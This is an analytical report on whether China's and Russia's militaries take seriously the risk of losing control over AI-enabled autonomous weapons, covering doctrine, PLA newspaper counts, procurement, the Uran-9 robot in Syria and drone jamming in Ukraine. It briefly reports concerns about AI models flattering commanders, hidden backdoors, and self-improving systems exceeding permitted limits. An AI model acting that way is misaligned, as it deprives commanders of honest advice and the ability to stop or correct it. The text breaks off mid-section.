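# Do the Chinese and Russian militaries take loss of control over autonomous weapons seriously?

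## What losing control of a weapon means, and three answers to the question

China and Russia are both building weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, follow and attack targets. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answers to the Communist Party and calls this part of its modernization "intelligentization". Russia's military depends heavily on drones in the war against Ukraine and is adding AI to them. Officers and researchers in both countries have warned in print that commanders could lose control of such weapons. Outside analysts disagree about whether these warnings affect what the two militaries buy and do, partly because "loss of control" covers several largely unrelated dangers.

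### One drone and three human roles

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

A small attack drone might carry a camera, an explosive charge and a radio link to its operator. If the software outlines a vehicle on the operator's screen and waits for approval before attacking, the human is in the loop. If the software chooses the vehicle and starts the dive while the operator watches and can abort, the human is on the loop. If the software chooses the vehicle and nobody can intervene in time, because jamming has cut the link or the dive lasts half a second, the human is out of the loop.

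One drone can pass through all of these conditions in a single flight. Many drones carry terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the last stretch, often after the radio link is lost. Whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person or the software selects the target, which a bystander can't see. If the operator picked a vehicle before the link broke, the software only steers the drone to a target that a person selected. But if the software is allowed to switch to a different vehicle when the first one drives under a bridge, the drone selects its own targets.

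Some armed forces already accept weapons that a human only supervises. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each shot, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*. A 2023 US directive allows similar "operator-supervised" weapons for defence against mass attacks, when people could die in the time it takes to approve each shot. Full autonomy remains rare, however, and the scholarly book *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* describes weapons completely beyond human control as largely "a conceptual possibility". Some of the Chinese and Russian warnings therefore concern weapons that neither country has yet.

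A person can also be formally in the loop but exercise little control. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, a Canadian peace research institute's analysis of Russian command software, points to automation bias, operators' tendency to over-trust a machine's output, particularly when short of time. An operator who approves every vehicle the software outlines, taking less than two seconds for each, adds very little judgment to the software's choice.

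### Four ways to lose control

Loss of control means that a weapon acts against its commander's intention or that the commander cannot stop it. The most ordinary cause is failure or enemy interference. A drone's software may mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle because its training pictures contained few tractors, or an enemy may jam the drone, deceive its sensors or capture it. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) found that writers in the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the army, discuss dangers including biased training data and unmanned weapons that do not follow their operators' commands. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) translates two of the newspaper's contributors, who wrote that design flaws, program defects and operating errors may make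 smart weapons "short-circuit", and that nobody would then know whether to blame the designer, the producer or the user.

Leaders can also lose control of a crisis because it moves too fast, even if every weapon works as designed. Suppose two fleets of drones patrol the same strait, each with orders to return fire. One mistaken shot could start an exchange that ends before any minister hears of it. Takagi also reports concern in the PLA Daily that operations may outpace political decision-makers and that unmanned weapons may make unintended first strikes more likely.

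A military can also lose control of a system that changes or acts in a way nobody can stop. A drone that keeps learning in service might behave next month in ways no one has tested. In a 2019 article that Metcalf cites, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science went much further and warned of a self-evolving "super intelligence" that might enslave humanity. Takagi found other Chinese military writers who expect AI to upgrade itself at high speed in future wars and welcome this as a source of novel tactics. Russian military scholars make more modest predictions. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, a comparison of the two countries' military debates, report that the Russians expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop and usually reject "terminator" androids altogether.

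Finally, a political leadership can lose control of its own army when its officers are unreliable. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, recounts that by August 2026, five of the six men whom Xi Jinping, the party's leader, had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. Lim connects the purges with the army's turn to AI, writing that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes that machines will make up for them. For Russia, *Russia's Selective Adaptation*, from the London defence institute RUSI, contrasts flexible tactics with rigid higher command and reads this as a sign of insecurity at the top.

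Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. The obvious defence against jamming is a drone that needs no radio link, but nobody can call such a drone back. A leader who doubts his generals may want machines to make more decisions, even if his engineers would advise fewer. An army can therefore loosen one kind of control because it cares a great deal about another. Public discussion tends to treat the different kinds as one. A commentary in China-US Focus, for instance, calls for Beijing and Washington to prevent "technological and operational loss of control" as if a single policy could prevent both.

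### Three answers

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, holds that the concern is real and that the PLA is "deeply aware of the dangers and limitations of AI". Chinese and Russian officers would have reason to worry even if they were not humane, because a drone that attacks its own side's trucks, or opens fire while the leadership is still negotiating, is a bad weapon by any army's standard. The Chinese defence experts in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reason this way. They fear that untrustworthy AI could start or widen wars, kill civilians and hit friendly forces, and they add that it may fight less well. The analyst Samuel Bendett told Breaking Defense (2021) that Russian defence ministry statements kept a human "firmly in the loop", on the ground that no machine can reproduce a soldier's experience.

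But an army may recognize a danger without being willing to give up much to avoid it. Takagi notes that some PLA Daily contributors want officers to judge AI by what it may become. They cite the horse manure that once covered London's streets, which seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced horses, and suggest that many problems of conventional warfare may disappear in the same way. A reader who accepts that argument can agree with every warning about AI and still support developing it.

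Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, finds that the official assurances forbid very little. Mako argues in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that China's proposed ban covers only weapons that combine five traits, one of which is that nobody can terminate the attack. The drone described above would fall outside such a ban as soon as its maker added a working abort button, however freely its software picked targets. *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), also by Mako, reports that Russia affirms that humans remain responsible for lethal force but leaves each state to decide how and sees no need for new rules. On this account, both governments can endorse human control and keep developing nearly everything they want.

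In Mako's example from Ukraine, Russian operators with full real-time control of cable-guided drones have deliberately attacked civilians. Control ensures that a weapon does what its commander intends, but not that the intention is lawful. Even if a Russian general sincerely wanted to keep control of drones, that would not make civilians safer.

The charge of empty words fits diplomats better than military journals, because Chinese specialists writing in Chinese for each other have no foreign audience to reassure. They may still have domestic audiences in mind. Lim observes that when officers defend the commander's final say over AI, they also defend the standing of the officer corps against both algorithms and politicians. Officers could still believe this argument even though it serves their interests.

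The remaining answer is that both militaries want control, in the sense of reliability, command authority and, in China, party rule, but will give up some of it when an enemy gains speed. Metcalf, of the University of Virginia, describes the Chinese version as a choice between "autonomy or control". The party demands absolute control of the army, but the operator of an autonomous drone must at some point hand it over to its software, and as of 2022 PLA doctrine did not accept that handover. Metcalf nevertheless thought it would be surprising if the PLA did not adopt such weapons once it had solved the problem to its own satisfaction, whatever it said in public. Engineers can meet a requirement for this kind of control, whereas better software would not remove a moral objection to machines that kill.

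Bendett comes closest to holding this view about Russia. In *Russian military debates AI development and use* (2023), Bendett writes that the ministry leaves the final decision with a human commander, but that the growing speed of combat may make it hard for the commander to decide correctly. Bendett adds that some Russian experts expect robots to take over these decisions eventually. In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), Bendett writes that the further behind Moscow thinks it has fallen, the more risk it may accept in deploying AI. Puranen and Kukkola found the same order of priorities among Russian scholars, who acknowledge the risks of an AI arms race but regard falling behind as a threat to national security and sovereignty.

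Suspicion alone can set off this mechanism. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues from the American side that an adversary that lets machines observe, decide and act without human approval will operate at machine speed, while a side that waits for approval will not. A Chinese or Russian planner can make the same argument about the United States. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that a PLA Daily commentary in spring 2026 pointed to the use of AI in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran and called it "inevitable" that the PLA would embrace the technology.

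This account has its own weakness, since it can fit almost any fact. It can explain an army keeping humans in the loop as a sign that the army values control, and an army removing them as a response to pressure. To be useful, the account has to predict where human approval will disappear first, which should be where jamming or enemy speed makes waiting for approval a serious disadvantage. Approval should last longest where a delay does little harm.

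### Where the answers part

The answers lead to different expectations about the two militaries' doctrine, purchases and conduct in war, and about what their governments will agree to.

| Answer | Doctrine and purchases | Use in war | Limits that bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concern is real | Armies pay for testing, abort functions and human approval | Commanders hold back weapons they do not trust | Governments accept limits that also protect their own forces |
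| The words cost nothing | Development proceeds as if nobody had warned | Forces use whatever works | Governments refuse, or ban only what nobody wants |
| Control matters until speed matters more | Armies pay for reliability and tighter command | Human approval goes first where it slows the attack | Governments refuse limits that a faster rival might ignore |

The treaty column is the least useful for telling the three answers apart. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a UN weapons conference in November 2026 closed without a mandate to negotiate rules after Russia refused the word "negotiate". A government might have done that because it thought the danger imaginary, or because it took the danger seriously and expected its rivals to cheat. Purchases and battlefield conduct distinguish the answers better, because an army has to give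 up money, time or targets to be cautious there.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about a military's priorities is stronger when it is harder to fake, so conduct in war is the strongest evidence. It is also the hardest to interpret, because wreckage rarely shows whether an operator or the software chose the target. CNAS cautioned in 2024 that outsiders could hardly tell whether Russia had used any AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, and that Russian statements often greatly overstate the country's military capability.

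The PLA publishes requests for proposal, which invite companies to bid for a product or research project. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls a study of thousands of these documents "unusually direct evidence" of what the PLA's AI investments look like. The Georgetown University research programme behind that study also produced CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay on how fast China is bringing AI into its forces. A request shows that an office wanted something enough to seek bids for it, but not whether it was delivered, whether it works, or what rules its users follow. Public requests also leave out secret purchases.

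Doctrine is weaker evidence than purchases because, although it tells officers what their superiors expect, wartime practice can depart from it. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that Russian doctrine reserves decisions for human commanders, while new software at the front has cut the time from detecting a target to hitting it from hours to minutes. Less evidence is available on China. Metcalf could find no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI.

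Professional journals are the best source on what specialists worry about, but a poor guide to what their ministries will do. Bresnick thinks authors are unlikely to deliberately mislead their own colleagues, but allows that they may censor themselves and makes no claim about their influence. Metcalf says PLA researchers often write indirectly, so an author who is uneasy about accountability will summarize Western scholars with the same concern and leave the recommendation to the party. Puranen and Kukkola note that Russian journals tended toward futuristic visions while the ministry kept planning for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence. CSIS therefore also followed more than 150 Telegram channels and groups where Russian engineers and volunteers discuss what breaks and how they fix it.

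Official newspapers and diplomatic statements are the weakest evidence of what a military believes, but they are good evidence of what it has committed to. Nothing appears in the PLA Daily without authorization, so an officer who rejects the official position on human command cannot say so there, and one who repeats it may not believe it. Lim therefore treats the newspaper's insistence on human command as evidence "not of institutional sincerity but of institutional commitment", because the army has authorized this position for years and has declined to revise it as its enthusiasm for AI has grown. A lack of coverage is also hard to interpret. Lim found no article that connects the purges with false reporting that could corrupt the data on which military AI depends, but open sources cannot show whether nobody in the army has seen the connection or nobody may print it.

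## Chinese military warnings, doctrine and purchases

### How often the warnings appear

PLA Daily prints far more about AI than it did in 2018. The scholar Takagi read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023 and found that 132 dealt with the military use of AI. Takagi does not say how many of those warned about losing control.

The warnings appear alongside ambitions that would make control harder. One contributor urged manufacturers to prevent flaws in design and production and warned against separating a weapon completely from human control. Others wanted a human in the loop because a machine without empathy or any grasp of the laws of war might kill innocent people indiscriminately. But some contributors also expected AI first to advise the commander, then to draft whole operational plans, and finally to dominate decisions from planning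 through combat. Writers on drone swarms looked forward to "emergent" behaviour, which an engineer worried about control would want to test for. In such behaviour, many simple drones together do things that no single drone could.

Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for keyword combinations. The percentages below are shares of each year's AI articles.

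| PLA Daily articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| affirm the human commander's final authority over AI | 45 (4.7%) | 153 (6.1%) | 3.4 times |
| link AI to the quality or management of data | 9 (0.9%) | 77 (3.1%) | 8.6 times |

The share of articles affirming the commander's authority therefore rose modestly. Part of the rise may come from a change in the articles' topics, since the number linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years. Among those articles, the share affirming the commander's authority rose only slightly.

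Keyword counts cannot distinguish an article that argues at length for human command from one that merely repeats the phrase in its last paragraph. A share of 6% does not show indifference, because many articles on AI cover subjects such as logistics or training, where nobody has to decide whether to fire. An article can also affirm the commander's authority without warning that the commander could lose it.

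Interest in data grew much faster. Contributors describe failures that any army would want to fix, such as a model that directs fire at secondary targets because its training data was skewed, and systems that score well in evaluation but have little real ability.

### What the writers worry about

The most far-reaching warning came from two authors at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains its most senior commanders. One of them, Hu, held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) describes a dilemma over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. If an army refuses to let AGI fire weapons, the technology loses much of its power to deter, but if the army allows it, machines decide who lives and dies. Rong and Hu cite the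 AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and they ask whether people could control a powerful AGI at all.

They advise keeping AI under human control, but also "boldly embracing" AGI and guarding against an enemy using it in a surprise attack. The article seems to have had little influence. Its English translator found no follow-up in PLA writing, which in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

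Later warnings in PLA Daily concern more immediate problems. In June 2026 a contributor called AI models' tendency to flatter their users a "severe threat" to military operations, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A flattering system endorses the plan its user already prefers and leaves out the alternatives. This matters for the PLA's promise that commanders will decide, because a commander who relies on such a system has the final say without the independent check that would make it useful.

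Three other contributors wrote about humanoid combat robots, which are still far from large-scale military use. Dang reports in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters* that they feared "indiscriminate killings" and accidental deaths, and asked the military to conduct ethical and legal research. Their concerns included legal charges and moral condemnation, which is unusual in a literature where the concern is mostly whether the weapons will work.

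Bresnick collected 130 articles on military AI published in Chinese specialist journals from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and most of the others came from the defence industry and civilian universities. Bresnick chose these articles because they raised problems, so they cannot show how common such worries were. Some authors argued that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and others complained that China was developing unmanned boats and submarines without robust standards. Authors disagreed about how to counter jamming. Some wanted communications networks that were harder to disrupt, while others wanted drones that depended less on communications. Unlike the first remedy, the second gives up some of a commander's ability to call off an attack.

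*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The writers of these articles worried about scarce data, hidden backdoors, officers who understand AI poorly, and machine errors so unlike human ones that users might overlook them. Some had begun to work on remedies. For example, scholars at the PLA's Army Research Institute developed a framework for assessing how vulnerable the army's AI systems are. But the review found little about AI acting outside human control or escalating a crisis.

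This seems to conflict with Takagi, who found both subjects in PLA Daily. The difference probably comes mainly from the sources. Most of the journals in the RAND review are engineering titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, whose authors solve technical problems, whereas PLA Daily's theory pages publish essays on the future of war. If so, officers who write about strategy discuss runaway escalation more than the engineers who build the systems do. Wang and colleagues could not tell why the subject was missing, but they suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested, may discuss it only in classified journals, or may leave it to civilian specialists.

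When PLA authors do write about escalation, they sometimes present it as an American problem. The RAND review quotes scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, who warn that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" quicker to intervene abroad. The defence ministry did the same on 11 March 2026. Asked about the US military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that people must control all relevant weapon systems to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

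Six weeks later, PLA Daily urged the army to integrate AI faster in a commentary on the war against Iran. Liu reports that the commentary recommended homing weapons that find their targets despite electronic interference, and swarms that form up and attack on their own. It also called for a human in the loop. These positions are compatible only if "in the loop" is meant loosely. A homing weapon that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to stop, so a person can control it only by deciding whether to launch it and what it may attack.

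### Civilian scholars and unofficial talks

Chinese civilians discuss loss of control more directly. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. It defines loss of control as an AI system failing to operate according to the objectives people intended, or people being unable to effectively oversee it and intervene. This covers a drone that attacks the wrong truck, or one that attacks the right truck after its operator has lost the ability to stop it.

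Its author, the military-law scholar Li Qiang, also suggests applying two tests from international law to AI systems by analogy. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it pays for, trains or equips the group and also helps to organize or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Under these tests, a commander who sends a swarm to search a valley for vehicles would have overall control of the swarm, but might not have effective control of any single attack. The PLA has given general assurances about human control without specifying which of the two it means.

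The entry does not show that the PLA accepts any of this. Li works at a civilian university, and most of the measures in the entry come from a civilian AI safety framework. These include regular tests by developers and filters on model output, but they don't cover how a soldier should stop a weapon.

Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts could put such questions to officers. Wang and colleagues propose uncontrolled AI and escalation as subjects for future dialogue because PLA authors write so little about them. Neither their study nor the Tsinghua entry names a serving PLA officer who has taken part in such talks, so civilian interest is weak evidence of the armed forces' views. The evidence would be stronger if serving officers joined the talks or if PLA regulations adopted the civilian definitions. The only agreement between the two governments on this subject, which Presidents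 Biden and Xi reached in 2024, concerns nuclear weapons.

### Doctrine: from approval to supervision

If the warnings affected doctrine, published rules would state which attacks a person must approve and when supervision alone is enough. Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and deliberately kept its definitions of the term vague.

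The nearest substitutes are textbooks and professional debate. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) reports that the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. According to the textbook, armies will gain an advantage in decision-making by combining machine intelligence with human judgment. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) found that Chinese authors in the wider debate assumed joint decision-making by people and machines would become normal. In that model, AI shares command and decision-making with human officers rather than only advising them, and each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

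Contributors to PLA Daily reconcile autonomy with the commander's final authority through delegation. Lim reports that they describe a progression from human in the loop to on the loop to out of the loop, in which commanders hand over limited autonomy but keep the power to intervene. An officer can therefore affirm the commander's final authority and still let a machine attack without approval. For this reason, the growing number of such affirmations in PLA Daily is weak evidence of whether the PLA will require a person to approve each attack.

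Swarms make the question urgent because one operator cannot approve the separate actions of hundreds of drones. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the American research organization CNA, reviews Chinese writing on drones. It describes how writers at PLA institutions want to use swarms, especially in an invasion or blockade of Taiwan. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen of the National University of Defense Technology lists "algorithmization" among the advantages of a swarm. Wu means that algorithms handle large amounts of information, giving the swarm abilities beyond those of a human operator.

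Wu sees a danger in this because an enemy might decipher the algorithms, and proposes stronger encryption, different codes for different parts of the swarm, and frequent code changes. This is a serious concern about losing control, but only to an enemy, and encryption would not stop a swarm that misidentified a column of refugees.

Some research goes further toward removing human control. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice about an article in The Diplomat, describes PLA-linked work on lethal swarms for city fighting that could strike with minimal human oversight. This research is not doctrine, and the PLA may never adopt it. But it fits the expectation that human approval will disappear first where waiting for it is the greatest disadvantage, as in cities, where buildings block radio signals and street fighting leaves little time.

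When Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, assessed Chinese AI weapons for the Brookings Institution in 2020, they were largely still being researched and tested, and outsiders could not easily judge their maturity. According to Ditter, PLA authors wrote that year that Chinese work on drone swarms was still at the theoretical stage. But by 2020 a state-owned electronics company had tested a truck that could launch 48 small fixed-wing drones, and in May 2021 Chinese state television reported the test of a launcher for up to 200. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, released in March 2021, called for "intelligentized weapons and equipment". Unmanned units took part in the military parade of September 2025.

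Chinese military hardware has advanced more visibly than its autonomy. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of machines coordinating with one another in combat in PLA publications up to July 2025, and no evidence of use. A truck that launches 200 drones is not evidence that the drones can choose their own targets, or that the PLA would let them.

### Purchases: what the requests ask for

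*China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests examined had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many products to see which worked.

One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Such a system could direct surveillance, pass targets from sensors to weapons or coordinate missile attacks. If the aircraft were armed and one operator needed ten seconds to judge each target, approving one target per aircraft would take more than 13 minutes. A system of this size therefore suits surveillance, or armed aircraft that a person supervises as a group, much better than it suits an army that wants a person to approve every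 shot in a fast battle.

None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues quote specifies a manual takeover, an abort function or a reliability test for a weapon. PLA buyers do set exact requirements for some other equipment. One request for surveillance cameras required a face-recognition error rate below one in ten million.

The documents do not support that conclusion. The study found no requests for major weapons systems, and it largely set aside robotics and autonomous vehicles, where a requirement for an abort button would most likely appear. It also quotes only some of the documents. The originals are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily search them for clauses the study does not mention.

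Some of the PLA's purchases help to preserve control. Its requests include algorithms to counter jamming and networks that carry data within swarms. A radio link that survives jamming lets a supervisor call drones back, but it also lets drones share targets, so the PLA would want such links even if it had no concern about autonomy. Buying them therefore does not prove caution. Still, the PLA is paying to keep drones connected while its newspaper recommends weapons that can work without a connection.

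Little is public about the PLA's ground robots, which are among the systems most relevant to loss of control. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says four-legged robots, which Chinese media call "wolves", are central to the PLA's effort to bring AI into front-line units. It argues that robots could be especially useful against Taiwan, where the PLA would face poor communications and heavy early casualties. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* describes a November 2024 PLA tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether the tender was fulfilled. State media have shown armed robot dogs in drills, but a photograph cannot show whether a soldier or the software decides when the robot fires.

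CSET promised to analyse the requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles in later work. Its follow-up, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), used the same documents but covered computing chips. The promised study was not among the reports CSET listed for September 2026. Without it, readers cannot tell from public sources whether the PLA asks manufacturers for a way to stop its armed robots.

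## Russian military thought and the use of autonomous systems in Syria and Ukraine

Russian officers have published less than Chinese officers about losing control of intelligent weapons, but they have far more experience of using drones and robots in combat. There is therefore less evidence of what Russian officers believe, but more of what their army does when its radio links fail.

### A human decision, for now

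The defence ministry leaves the final decision to a human commander for now, but some Russian military thinkers expect that role to shrink. As Bendett describes their vision, people would mainly monitor the battlefield, review the decisions of robotic systems and supervise the issuing of attack commands. This would move them from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

In 2020, Vitaly Davydov, deputy head of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, the counterpart to the American defence research agency DARPA, predicted that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively. But he also said that people would always have to set the machines' tasks and control their actions, according to Anna Nadibaidze's study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2022). The two statements are compatible if control means giving a robot its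 mission, but not if it means approving each shot.

Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at the state arms corporation Rostec, said in 2019 that many weapons Rostec was developing could select a target themselves, and that a person who switches one to fully autonomous mode "must be 100% certain that the target is right". This standard is strict, but it applies only when the operator switches modes, so it doesn't cover a case where a bus drives in front of a target tank a minute later.

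At home, Russian ministers have boasted about autonomy. A 2014 defence ministry programme aimed to make 30% of Russia's combat power robotic, with partial or full autonomy, by 2025. In May 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Russia had begun producing robots that could fight on their own, while Russian diplomats were telling the UN that such weapons did not yet exist. The diplomats were closer to the truth, since the Foreign Policy Research Institute found that most of Russia's unmanned vehicles were still in development and that operators steered the ones in service by remote control.

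### Which dangers Russian authors write about

The fullest Russian list of dangers comes from Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general who led one of the defence ministry's main weapons research institutes and now heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. Burenok (2021), in *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, named eight problems, and about half of them concern control:

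- A commander cannot fairly answer for a war crime by an AI system, because the commander "cannot control" it, especially if it has human-level intelligence.
- Hackers could insert malicious programs that distort what the system does.
- Jamming, electromagnetic radiation, blast or shell fragments could drive an advanced system into something like human madness.
- A system that improves itself might go beyond permitted limits, and nobody knows whether software or hardware could hold it back.

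The others are compliance with the laws of war, development by rogue states or terrorists, humane treatment of the wounded and of prisoners, and soldiers who stop learning their trade because a machine does it for them. Burenok saw no convincing technical or legal solution to the problems facing developers. He dismissed the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include an ability to switch off misbehaving systems, as good intentions with no means of carrying them out. He also reported some specialists' view that an international agreement and domestic regulations were needed to make safeguards compulsory. Russia's diplomats reject new international rules, so a senior military scientist could evidently publish views that differed from the official position.

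The general gave the subject much less space in *Military Thought*, the journal of the Russian General Staff. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviewed that article for the NATO Defense College. The general's article lists five obstacles to military AI, all of which concern making the technology work, such as modelling human reasoning and understanding spoken commands in an emergency. Only the conclusion warns that letting a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is "a very risky path". The article also argues that engineers will find it easier to automate a weapon than a headquarters, because a weapon has a narrower task. If that is right, software will take over decisions to fire before decisions about where to send a division.

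Other authors mention a machine turning on people only in passing. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Armament and Economics*, concede that a conflict between AI and people cannot be ruled out, citing a short story called "War of the Machines" in a footnote. They take the reliability of military AI more seriously and propose using methods from educational testing to measure how far users can trust a system. At a Russian military university, Nikolaev and Abramov developed indicators for the risks of using AI in the analytical work of military authorities, rather than in weapons.

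Most of the recurring worries in Bendett's survey of the debate are about competence. Some defence ministry researchers point out that a neural network learns only from experts' knowledge and manuals, so it would miss the risky improvisation a good commander might try under pressure. Before the invasion of Ukraine, officials also complained that decision-makers were unprepared for AI and that specialists were scarce, and many programmers have since left Russia. The survey does not describe anyone warning that a weapon might escape its operator's control.

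Nobody appears to have counted Russian articles on loss of control, as Lim did for PLA Daily, so how often Russian authors discuss it is unknown. Puranen and Kukkola, who searched a decade of Russian military periodicals, date the warnings about ethical and legal risks to the early 2020s. They cite a 2021 article in *Military Thought* by Galkin and Stepanov on the safety of military AI, and a 2023 article by Durnev, Guseva and Kladukhin on the need to assess its risks. They conclude that Russian scholars see AI more as a threat than as an opportunity, but these scholars mainly fear what AI in foreign hands could do to nuclear deterrence and Russian sovereignty.

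Russia's open record is also thinner than China's in other ways. Fink found much excited Russian media coverage of individual robots but little serious analysis, and singled out Burenok as an exception. Bendett suspects that the more detailed arguments have continued in classified settings, so the shortage of public analysis may reflect secrecy as much as indifference.

### The 2022 concept and the gaps around it

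In 2022 the defence ministry adopted a "Concept of Activities of the Armed Forces" for developing and using weapons with AI. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability. Bendett wrote in May 2023 that the ministry had published one official document on AI across the military, released that March, which enshrined human control over "many aspects" of AI's use. This is probably the 2022 concept, although Bendett does not name it. If so, the text is public, but how the armed forces apply it remains hidden. Neither Mako nor Bendett mentions any rule in it on when an operator must approve an attack or what a drone must do when it loses its link.

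Neither international nor Russian law required a person to take part when a robot kills, according to a Russian military-journal article written after the invasion of Ukraine and translated in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022). The article added that without rules on AI weapons, nobody could be punished for breaking them. It called for the state to list the decisions that only people may make and the weapons that AI must never operate. A ministry concept is a statement of policy and does not by itself make such limits legally binding.

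The ministry's working definition leaves another gap. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes it, an autonomous weapons system is unmanned equipment "that is not a munition" and that works by remote control, autonomously or both. A robot tank would qualify even if a soldier steered it remotely. Read literally, the definition would exclude the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles over an area and then destroys itself by diving into its target, even if its software chose its own targets, because the Lancet is usually classed as a loitering munition.

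### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is an unmanned tracked vehicle with a cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and a flamethrower. Soldiers drive it and fire its weapons by radio from a separate control post. Russia tested it in Syria, and in 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Among buildings, the operators could control it only up to 300 to 500 metres away, instead of the several kilometres expected. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

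The danger was that an armed vehicle stood in a Syrian town while its crew could neither steer it nor call it back, and an enemy could have destroyed or captured it. For a commander this is a serious loss of control, and it can happen without advanced AI. Nothing in these figures suggests that the robot acted on its own.

The developers then worked to correct the failures. The Uran-9 took part in the large Zapad exercise in 2021. The article that CNA translated reports that during that year's exercises, operators controlled such machines in real time from 1.5 kilometres away. That is at least three times the range in Syria, although a training ground may have had fewer buildings and less interference. The head of the land forces announced that a trial period of service would start in 2022, and the ministry planned a first unit of combat robots.

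The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes the Uran-9 as able to operate autonomously as well as by remote control. The army could have responded to the lost links by relying on the autonomous mode, but in the exercises it kept the human operator and used a longer-range link. This is some evidence that the army valued control, but an army would do the same if the autonomous mode did not work well enough to trust near its own troops.

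### Why jamming leads to a cable or to software

The same problem arises in Ukraine on a far larger scale. According to CSIS, Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, a deputy head of Russia's unmanned forces, said that drones carry out up to 80% of all fire missions and that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day.

Most small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the steering commands travel by radio, and a jammer near the target transmits noise on the same frequencies. As the drone approaches, the noise grows stronger and the pilot's signal weaker, and hills or houses may block the signal once the drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds, when aiming matters most. Changing frequency helps until the enemy jams the new one.

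Russian units also jam each other. CSIS found that they compete for frequencies without coordination. It also found that a new part of their Groza fire-control software lets units reserve frequencies and plan routes that keep drones within radio range. This helps keep a person in control, though the Russians want it in order to lose fewer drones.

When better radios can't overcome jamming, an army has two main options. The first is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, as thin as fishing line, that unwinds from a spool in flight. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio jammers can't disrupt them, and the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until impact. The spool adds weight, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

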